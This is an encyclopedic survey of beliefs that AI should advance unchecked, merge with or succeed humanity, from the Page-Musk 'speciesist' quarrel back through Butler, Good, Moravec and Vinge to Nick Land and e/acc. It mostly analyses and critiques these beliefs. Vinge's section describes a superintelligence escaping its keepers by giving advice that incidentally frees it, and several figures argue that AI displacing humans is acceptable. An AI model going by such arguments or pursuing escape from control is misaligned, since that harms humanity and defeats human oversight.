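# Silicon Valley beliefs about technological progress and the replacement of humanity by AI

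## What the dispute is about and what the terms mean

Some people who build, fund or write about artificial intelligence (AI) want it to advance without restraint. Others want people to merge with machines, through brain implants or by copying minds into computers, and a smaller number believe that AI should replace humanity. These beliefs have a following in Silicon Valley, the technology industry around San Francisco, and critics both inside and outside that industry. Supporters and critics disagree about what AI will do, and at least as much about what people should want it to do.

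### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known episode in the dispute is a private quarrel between Larry Page, who co-founded Google, and his friend Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Accounts differ on much of what happened, but they agree that Musk said AI could endanger humanity and that Page called him a "speciesist", a word philosophers had used for people who discount the interests of animals.

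Max Tegmark, a physicist who was there, described the evening in *Life 3.0* (2017), six years before Musk told the story on television. He dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in the Napa Valley, and says the argument ran into the small hours. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free, and that life would have to be digital if it was ever to spread through the galaxy. He worried that needless fear would delay all this, or that armed forces would take over AI. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark understood Page's accusation to be that Musk treated some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

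*Ego, fear and money*, by Metz, Weise and colleagues at The New York Times (2023), also places the quarrel at the 2015 party, beside a fire pit, as guests moved closer to listen. The reporters spoke to two people who were there. In their account, Page expected that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity.

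In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) instead places the scene at Musk's birthday party in 2013. The date matters because Google announced its purchase of the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. A quarrel in 2013 would explain why Musk tried to stop the sale, but by 2015 he had already failed to stop it. The evidence favours 2015. Tegmark gives an exact day, and the Times reporters agree with him, though one of their two guests may have been Tegmark himself. Musk also placed the conversation in 2015 when he testified in April 2026, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The friends may also have had the same argument more than once. In a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, reported in Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*, Musk described long discussions while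 he was staying at Page's house and gave no date for the insult.

What Page thought about human extinction is harder to settle. Business Insider reported that in the Carlson interview, Musk summed up Page's belief as the view that all consciousness, digital or biological, deserves equal treatment. By 2026 his account was much starker. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk told the court he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. The first belief does not imply the second, because someone who gives digital and human minds equal standing has every reason to regard the death of all humans as a catastrophe. Tegmark recalls that Page was sure things would go well, which is different from not minding if they went badly. Musk also gave the starker version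 while suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a company whose existence he attributed to Page's insult.

None of these accounts includes Page's own recollection. The public knows of his view through Musk, a biographer to whom Musk gave close access, and guests at a party. In a rare remark of his own, at a TED event in 2014, Page said that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called that a worthy goal (Fortune, 2023). This praise for a friend's rocket company is weak evidence about what Page would choose if humans and digital minds came into conflict, but it fits badly with the idea that he did not care about human survival.

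Page's exact words are uncertain, but in Isaacson's version Musk argued that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe, and Page asked why consciousness in a machine would be any less valuable. This is a good reply to Musk's argument, which implies that humans are precious for their consciousness rather than their species. Musk then answered that he was "pro-human". Speciesism in the strict sense means giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species. Musk's second answer comes closer to that than his first, and a person who simply doubts that machines can feel anything is not a speciesist. Page's argument in Isaacson's version depends on machines becoming conscious, yet Tegmark recalls him dismissing the question of whether they would as a red herring earlier the same night.

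The two men also disagreed about how fast AI should advance, with Page fearing delay, and about who should control it. While trying to block the sale of DeepMind, Musk told the company's co-founder Demis Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry", according to Isaacson. Their views on merging with machines were closer. Page predicted it, and Musk told the court in 2026 that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, pursued AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

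### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. Definitions vary. Tegmark's is stricter and requires the system to match humans at any cognitive task. The editors' introduction to *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), a book extract by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, defines AGI as AI that can reason as well as humans and learn new skills beyond its initial training. A system that does most office work could therefore count as AGI under one definition but fail Tegmark's because it lacks a single skill. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some people expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, through AI systems that repeatedly improve their own design.

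Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment alone does not guarantee any particular future for humanity, since makers can intend very different things. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes people who want an aligned superintelligence so that it can help them leave biology behind. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that others think aligning AI with human values would be a mistake because AI could become morally better than its makers.

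A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The term covers both people radically altered by technology and machines that were never people. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and the bounds of intelligence, so it aims at the first kind of posthuman. One route that transhumanists discuss is mind uploading, the proposed copying or transfer of a person's mind into a computer, which nobody has yet done.

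Succession means that the leading role in the world passes from humans to AI, whether or not humans survive. Replacement is the narrower case in which biological humans cease to exist. Successionism is the view that succession would be good and that people should welcome or pursue it. Torres objects that this word draws attention away from people who would rather see humans transformed out of existence than displaced by machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), expressed the successionist view in 2023 when he said that AI could displace humans from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Garrison Lovely quotes him in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

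Succession could happen without replacement. Stock argues that a superintelligence would not need to get rid of humans, because humans would be so useful to it as servants. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), imagines a gentler version, in which AIs and cyborgs live peacefully beside humans for a while and then leave to settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth. In both stories people go on eating, working and raising children, but they no longer decide anything important beyond their own affairs, and they survive because more powerful beings find them useful or leave them alone.

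Replacement could happen in several ways, though people tend to think only of the violent one. Alexander's example of violence is a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It feels no hatred and, in his telling, is not conscious. Many successionists would consider that outcome a disaster. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised a symposium on the subject in New York in September 2025, wants a "worthy" successor that carries consciousness further than humans could.

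If humans chose to transform themselves, there would be no victims in the ordinary sense. Suppose uploading works and, over a few generations, every living person chooses it. No biological humans would remain, so this would be replacement, but those who favour uploading would say that everybody survived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge" that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) Torres quotes the post in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* and takes it as a plan for human extinction. Altman's examples of a merge ranged from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. In a 2016 interview he called uploading the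 "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love it.

Humanity could also die out through low birth rates, without anyone deciding that it should. Alexander suggests in passing that this might happen because artificial partners had become more fun than real ones. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to about one after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years at thirty years per generation. The low rate would have to hold everywhere for all that time, but nobody would have to be harmed or forced.

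### Six positions

Page and Musk were arguing about how fast AI should advance, what should become of biological humans, and who should decide. Six positions on these questions recur in the wider dispute. People who hold the same position also disagree with each other, so the answers below are only the usual ones.

| Position | How fast should AI advance? | What should become of biological humans? | Who should decide? |
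|---|---|---|---|
| Technology should advance as fast as possible | At full speed | Divided: a golden age for humans, or no special concern for them | Builders and markets, with little regulation |
| Humans should merge with machines | Fast enough to bring the means within reach | They should become something more, by implant, enhancement or uploading | Each person, for his or her own body and mind |
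| AI should succeed humanity | Fast, or at the pace that a worthy successor requires | They should give up the leading role; their survival is optional | In the end, the AI systems themselves |
| AI must be made safe so that a vast future can follow | No faster than safety work allows | They should survive the arrival of superintelligence; many expect posthumans later | Divided between careful companies and governments |
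| All these beliefs form one ideology or a religion | Not towards AGI or superintelligence | They should continue, neither displaced by AI nor turned into posthumans | The public, and not a few wealthy technologists |
| Humans should stay human and in charge | Only as fast as people can keep control | They should continue, with technology to heal and assist them | People, through institutions that answer to them |

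Both groups in the last two rows want humans to continue, but the critics in the fifth row also claim that the groups above them (accelerationists, transhumanists and safety advocates) share one family of ideas that is likely to lead to the same outcome. A person can want humans to stay in charge and still think that claim is wrong.

Two people can agree on how fast AI should be developed, and even on every AI bill, but want different futures. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued for speed on behalf of living humans in a 2023 essay, which said AI would make "everything we care about better" so long as regulators kept out of the way. Guillaume Verdon wants the same speed. He founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun online in 2022 that calls for the fastest possible development of technology. But he has written, as quoted by Vox, that e/acc "has no particular allegiance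 to the biological substrate", meaning bodies of flesh.

Similarly, someone who wants AI developed cautiously may still welcome a posthuman future. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021. According to Metz and colleagues, he planned to build AI under very tight controls. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also wrote that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres reads this sentence as a statement of the ultimate goal. On its face, it describes a possibility, and Amodei attached a warning about the risks.

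The third question bears on both of the others. At Faggella's symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. Carson's answer puts humans in charge but doesn't specify which humans, and Musk's complaint about Page shows how much that can matter. Musk, who later founded his own AI company, xAI, didn't want one man to control AI.

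In 2017 Tegmark sorted opinion partly by when people expected AGI, and included a group of "techno-skeptics", who thought it too distant to worry about. The table has no row for them because it sorts people by what they think should happen. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark in 2014 that he was 100 per cent sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. He could still have held any of the six positions on what should happen if it did.

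## How the idea of machine successors arose, 1863 to 2005

When Larry Page told Elon Musk that digital life was the next step in evolution, the idea was already about 150 years old. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. Less than four years later Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a well-known novelist, applied the theory to machines in a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. By the 1990s some of the leading researchers in AI also expected machines to succeed humans, but they looked forward to it.

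### Butler's letter

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler described machinery as a new kingdom of life, which had followed the plants and animals and was developing far faster than either. Machines do not breed, so he replaced natural selection with selection by people, who keep and copy the machines that serve them and let the others die out. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also identified a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was left over from a broad base that kept the heat off the table.

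Butler concluded that humans were building their own successors. He thought machines would surpass people in power and also in self-control, because they would feel no envy, ambition or guilt. Humans would become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and might well live better as a result. The machines would have good reason to treat humans kindly, because they would depend on humans to feed, repair and build them. He admitted that this reason would weaken if machines ever learned to reproduce by themselves, but he thought that was a remote prospect.

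After this cheerful picture, Butler called for an immediate war to the death against machines. He argued that more people spent their lives tending machines every year, and that if it was already impossible to destroy them all, human servitude had begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this, since in the same letter he imagined a courtship between steam engines. His argument is also incomplete. If human use determines which machines survive, it should favour those that serve people, and Butler's only explanation of how servants become masters is that people come to depend on them. But a country can depend on its power stations without taking orders from them. Butler's machines had no goals or plans of their own, and the story needed both to become a forecast. The mathematician Alan Turing, who helped to found computer science, made that forecast in a 1951 talk. He expected thinking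 machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked the letter.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described how machines could improve without humans to select them. His argument is short:

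1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design still better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

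Good's argument begins with a machine that already outdoes everyone, so he also had to explain how engineers would build one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build an ordinary mind could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good (1962) had already argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that whoever could build a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence could build one with a baby's at many times the cost, and one with the baby Newton's for a little more.

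Step 3 works only if each improvement makes the next one about as easy, a premise Good left out. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the next improvement is 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. The process never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If every generation improved by 10 per cent, the ninth would be more than twice as good as the first and there would be no limit. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought this unlikely, but he gave no argument about the rate of improvement. Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because modern computers are designed by thousands of specialists working together. A machine could outdo any one of them and still fall short of their combined work, which it would have to beat.

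Under the condition in step 4, people would have to rely on the machine's advice about how to control it, but they could trust that advice only if the machine were already on their side. Good had written in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1962 he wanted only one such machine to exist, under the control of the United Nations. He supposed, half joking, that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to join together.

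Even so, Good opened his best-known paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A colleague had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good wrote that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might also become redundant. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the writer James Barrat reports that in 1998 Good wrote a note about himself saying he suspected "survival" should have read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

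Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1964 he thought it would more likely than not happen before the end of the century.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected machines to leave humans behind, but he thought people could be glad of it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would equal humans within forty years, and he called them the children of our minds. He expected people to live well from the robots' work for a time, after which the robots would go off to seek their fortunes and humanity would fade away like an aged parent.

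Moravec was optimistic partly because he identified humanity mostly with its culture. People already keep much of what they know in libraries and computers rather than in their genes, and machines do more each year to maintain it. In a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he predicted that machines would one day maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, free of human biology. He called this a "genetic takeover", a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began with crystals and that genes later replaced them. In the 1989 essay *After Life*, Moravec added that these machines would design even cleverer ones and take on projects that nobody can now imagine.

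His other reason was that people pass on their genes to their children, but most of what they have learned is lost when they die. Machines could keep that knowledge, and Moravec thought they might also preserve individual human minds through a form of uploading he described in the book.

Moravec's argument depends mostly on comparing robots to children. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because the children resemble them, and will probably love and laugh at many of the same things. Robots would share those traits only if someone managed to build them in. Families also keep having children after the grandparents die, whereas in Moravec's future no more human children need be born. Someone who values culture above all can be content with that, but Moravec gave less of an answer to people who care about the human beings themselves.

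Arithmetic set Moravec's book apart from earlier speculation. He began with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system, and compared it with computer programs that detect edges and motion. He explained in *The Universal Robot* that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina, which was the full power of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the day. Scaling up to the number of neurons in the whole brain gave ten trillion calculations a second, or the power of ten thousand Cray 2s. Moravec then projected the historical fall in the cost of computing into the future. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

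The two dates imply that the cost falls ten-thousandfold in about twenty years, or by half every eighteen months. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only about five years. Moravec soon made a correction of that size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that for his next book he had scaled up by volume instead of by neuron count, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the requirement to 100 trillion. Costs had meanwhile begun to fall faster, so he could keep 2030 as the date for the personal computer.

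### Minsky and Vinge

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, took up Moravec's phrase in Scientific American. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered yes, "but they will be our children". He reasoned that surgeons already replace worn-out body parts, and he expected them eventually to replace parts of the brain, and then all of it, with devices that could run a million times faster. Because people would thus turn themselves into machines, he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them".

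This works for the patients but not for minds that engineers build from scratch. Minsky's article covers those too, since he asks what our mind-children should know, how many to make and who should decide. A person whose neurons have been swapped one by one has some claim to be the same person, but a newly built robot has none, even if it runs on identical hardware, and it could well be one of "them". When Minsky presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. This worried him, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. His scientist friends had few such doubts and said they could use many centuries.

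Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, was much less comfortable with the idea of machine successors. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the expected event its lasting name. The singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which people's existing models of the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He credited Good with the basic mechanism but thought Good had avoided its worst implication, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

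Vinge also argued that nobody could control such a machine. If its keepers thought a million times more slowly than it did, each minute of theirs would give it nearly two years to devise helpful advice that would incidentally set it free. Strict rules built into its mind would make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. A legal ban would only ensure that someone else built one first. He thought human extinction was possible, and suspected it might not be the most frightening outcome. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors by linking themselves more closely with computers, though he was not sure this would be any safer.

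Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave machines short by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of progress, that would delay the match by about fifty years. But Vinge expected that if the minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it going.

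### Objections from inside computing

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine Wired. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime, and he then read Moravec with alarm. Joy believed the forecasts but objected to making them come true. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of materials and machines atom by atom) because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying machine or microbe can spread. Minsky had noted in his article that a machine that took a week to copy itself could have a billion copies within a year, and had concluded that people must take care. Joy went further and called for "relinquishment",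 meaning that scientists should give up certain lines of research altogether.

Vinge's point about competition applies to this proposal. Joy replied that countries had already given up biological weapons, first the United States on its own and then many others by treaty in 1972, and he wanted similar agreements with inspections. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then broke it by running a huge secret weapons programme. But most countries never built such weapons, and a robotics laboratory that needs vast computers may be easier to find than a laboratory that grows bacteria.

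Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, predicted a war over whether to build machine successors. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he described one side as "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines that he called artilects (short for "artificial intellects"), and the other as "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk human extinction. The Terrans would have to strike before the artilects existed. De Garis was torn but leaned towards the Cosmists. He expected the war late in this century and, by extrapolating a rise in the death tolls of past wars, predicted that it would kill billions. This estimate is poorly founded, because death tolls have not risen steadily and the deadliest war ended in 1945. His more useful observation was that the first violent conflict over machine successors could be between humans. Butler had called for war on the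 machines themselves in 1863, when nobody would have fought to defend them.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted the forecasts. In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people are only patterns of information and that faster chips will soon make computers the masters of the world. Lanier pointed out that software had not improved along with hardware. Large programs were brittle and full of errors, and they often got worse as computers became more powerful. He therefore thought Joy's fears and Kurzweil's hopes were equally misplaced. He also warned that people could make a computer seem intelligent by lowering their own standards.

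### How Moravec's forecasts have fared

In his essay, Lanier was in effect arguing against Moravec, who had said since the 1970s that a lack of computing power was the main thing holding AI back. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, had thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec attached dates and numbers to his view, so it can be checked.

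| When he made it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | A supercomputer doing a trillion operations a second in about 20 years, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | Correct: Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, passed that speed in 1996 |
| 1988 | Ten trillion in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Correct: Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million by 2004 |
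| 1988 | Ten trillion in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Early: a $499 games console had that peak speed in 2020 |
| 1994 | Robots with a reptile's senses and movement possible within the decade | Missed: in 2004 he compared the computers on his own company's vehicles to the brain of a guppy |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion in a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 | Close: a $1,999 graphics card had roughly that peak speed in 2025 |
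| 1988 | Machines equal to humans within forty years | Open until 2028 |

The console and the graphics card reach these speeds only on the kind of arithmetic used in graphics, so the match with Moravec's measure is rough. Still, he predicted the price of computing remarkably well over more than thirty years.

His forecasts for human-level machine intelligence were less steady. Around 1993, according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he expected machines to match people intellectually by 2040. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he gave 2050 as the date when robot brains would start to rival human intelligence. The goal was forty years away in 1988 and forty-two years away in 2008. By then, hardware matching his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power had existed for several years, but nothing like a human mind had appeared on it. That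 estimate covers the computing needed to run a brain but not to produce one, and today's AI systems need enormous amounts of computing for training before they can do anything useful.

Since then, the evidence has moved in Moravec's favour. In the 2010s researchers began to get steadily better results by training artificial neural networks on more data with more computing power. This was close to what Moravec had claimed about the link between AI and hardware in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Training also avoided much of Lanier's objection, because programmers no longer had to write the machine's abilities by hand. Good had expected this in 1964, when he predicted a large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. AI systems now write software and prove theorems at an expert level, and Moravec's original date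 of 2028 looks far less eccentric than it did in 2008.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected machines to follow the order of animal evolution, resembling insects first, then reptiles, then mammals, with human reasoning at the end. Instead, fluent language and advanced mathematics came well ahead of robots that can find their way around a strange kitchen as easily as a mouse. Moravec himself had given a good explanation in *The Universal Robot*. Abstract reasoning, he wrote, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and humans are not very good at it, whereas evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect sight and movement.

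## The view that technology should advance as fast as possible

In the 1990s few people in Silicon Valley shared Moravec's expectation that robots would inherit the world. Far more believed that computers and free markets would together make people freer and richer if governments stayed out of the way. Today's demand for the fastest possible progress grew partly out of this belief. It also has roots in a much darker English philosophy in which humans gain nothing.

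### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, gave the Silicon Valley belief its name in *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay for the magazine Mute. They described a union of hippies and yuppies, which combined the 1960s counterculture's hope that people could live as they liked, without bosses or officials, with the free-market economics of the 1980s. These ideas fit together badly, since an unregulated market still leaves many people working under bosses. Barbrook and Cameron thought that faith in technology hid this conflict, because if computer networks were going to bring both personal freedom and business success, nobody had to choose between them. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, also trace these contradictions to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and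 that society can only adapt to it.

Barbrook and Cameron mainly objected that entrepreneurs who credited the market alone had forgotten that American taxpayers paid for much of the early computer industry and the beginnings of the internet, mostly through the military. Their essay is a polemic, and they did not try to measure how many Californians held the belief. Barbrook was ambivalent about the belief, according to *Polemic Becomes Canon*, an interview with him (Schneider, 2023).

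In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the historian Fred Turner distinguished the student radicals, who wanted to change the government, from the people who left for rural communes because they had given up on politics. The commune-dwellers hoped to change society through new tools and new ways of thinking. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* offered both, mixing stoves and tents with books on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Most of the communes soon failed, but Brand's circle moved on to personal computers, and some of its members helped make the magazine *Wired*. On Turner's account, these hippies needed little persuading to favor small government because they had never expected much from government.

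### Nick Land and capital without humans

Homeland Security Newswire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* traces the word "accelerationist" to Roger Zelazny's 1967 science fiction novel *Lord of Light*, where it is the name of a group of revolutionaries. In 2010 the theorist Benjamin Noys applied the word to French philosophers of the 1970s who had wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. It is now most closely associated with Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s.

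Land wrote in "Machinic Desire" (1993) that what people take for the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence, which builds itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this requires causes to run backwards in time, but it also contains a more ordinary claim. A firm that automates makes more profit, spends it on better machines, and drives out its slower rivals, and nobody has to plan this. Markets also do a kind of thinking, since prices combine what millions of people know, and that thinking depends less on people as machines take over the work and then the decisions. Land therefore sees capital and machine intelligence as one process with humans as an early component, and he wrote in "Meltdown" (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

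This process still needs people in at least two roles. They are the customers, and their governments make the property and contract laws that firms need to make a profit. Machines might come to trade with each other, which would remove the need for human customers. The laws are harder to do without, and Land's argument works only if competition between states keeps any of them from using the law to slow the process.

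He also needs to explain why anyone should welcome the result. The philosopher Vincent Lê offered a reason in a June 2026 essay for Aeon, which Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes in a hostile summary. Lê reads accelerationism as an attack on human narcissism. On this reading, everybody dies and no human ideal will last, so people should stop believing that the universe revolves around them. This argument may counter vanity, but it gives no reason to want machines as successors, since whatever they value will presumably vanish one day too.

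### The physics argument of effective accelerationism

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), the announcement drew praise, criticism and bafflement. Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now runs the chip company Extropic. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, he recalled that the founders met in Twitter's audio rooms and bonded by mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation and often warns of AI catastrophe. In *The Automation Race*, the journalist Kevin Roose also describes e/acc as a cheeky response to the older movement.

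The theory behind the jokes appeared in July 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the latter another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It is a list of short points, and the argument in it goes roughly as follows:

1. Matter rearranges itself so as to extract energy from its surroundings and preserve itself. Life began in this way.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use).
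3. Evolution is a special case of this principle, and intelligence is a faster one. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to the most useful of them.
4. The process works best with variety and competition, so control from the top holds it back.
5. People should help the process to go faster, and should develop the means for intelligence to leave biology and spread to the stars.

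For the first two steps, Jezos and bayeslord cite the work of the physicist Jeremy England. They do not give his formula, but it is short enough to examine. In "Statistical physics of self-replication" (2013), England considered a system that is in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature and that can change from one condition, I, to another, II. He showed that

**Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [ P(I→II) / P(II→I) ]**

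Q is the average heat the system gives off during the change, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, so Q/kT is the entropy added to the surroundings. ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, measured in units of k. P(I→II) is the probability that a system starting in condition I will be in condition II after a given time, P(II→I) is the probability of the reverse, and ln is the natural logarithm.

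The right-hand side measures how hard the change is to undo. If both directions are equally likely, it is zero, and the inequality reduces to the ordinary second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy cannot fall. If the change is a million times likelier than its reversal, the right-hand side is about 13.8, and the change must produce at least that much entropy. One bacterium is much more likely to become two than two are to merge into one and turn back into food, so bacteria have to give off heat to multiply.

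England therefore proved that growth must produce at least a certain amount of entropy. This does not imply that anything producing that much entropy will grow. A kettle, for example, turns a lot of electricity into heat without building anything. The inequality also relates a change only to its own reversal, so it does not compare different futures. The best support for step 2 comes from "Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly" (2015), in which England did compare outcomes. One term in that result exponentially favours the outcome whose history involved absorbing and dissipating more work. But the result also depends on how much energy each outcome stores and how easily the system can reach it, and either of these can outweigh that term. The Sun, which has no intelligence, gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses.

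Even if step 2 is true, step 5 doesn't follow from it, because the first four steps describe what happens and the fifth is about what people ought to do. Jezos and bayeslord connect the two by speaking of the "will of the universe", but a tendency in physics is not a wish, and people resist such tendencies all the time. A reader made this point in a comment below the *Notes* by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

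The argument would be valid if it included the premise that whatever the universe favours is good. But that premise would also make the paperclip maximizer good, since it captures free energy on a galactic scale. Jezos and bayeslord reply that there is no need to worry about such "zombie" intelligence because conscious minds will outcompete it. They give no evidence for this, and the history of life gives some reason to doubt it, since bacteria still outweigh all the animals on Earth many times over.

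Defenders of e/acc could give a much better reply by no longer appealing to the universe's will. Most people value life and consciousness and want them to continue. Defenders can then use physics as practical advice, arguing that a civilisation that stops growing will run short of energy, lose out to others that grow, or die with its planet. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon along these lines, reporting that he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This version of e/acc starts from a value that many of its opponents share and avoids the error in step 5.

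It also loses its argument for speed. If civilisation could grow for billions of years, then even a small chance of extinction would be much worse than a ten-year delay. Jezos and bayeslord would answer with step 4, which they base on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population faster when fitness varies more. That is a good reason to let many companies try different things. But selection works by removing failures, so it needs survivors, and there is only one human species, which a single failed experiment could wipe out.

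E/acc differs most clearly from ordinary optimism about technology in its statement that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jezos and bayeslord explicitly contrast this with transhumanism, and compare people who insist on the human form to those who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Some of the founders, including Verdon, call themselves "post-humanists" in the *Notes*. This view is compatible with wanting every living person to flourish, but if biological life and growth ever came into conflict, the theory would give no reason to favour biological life.

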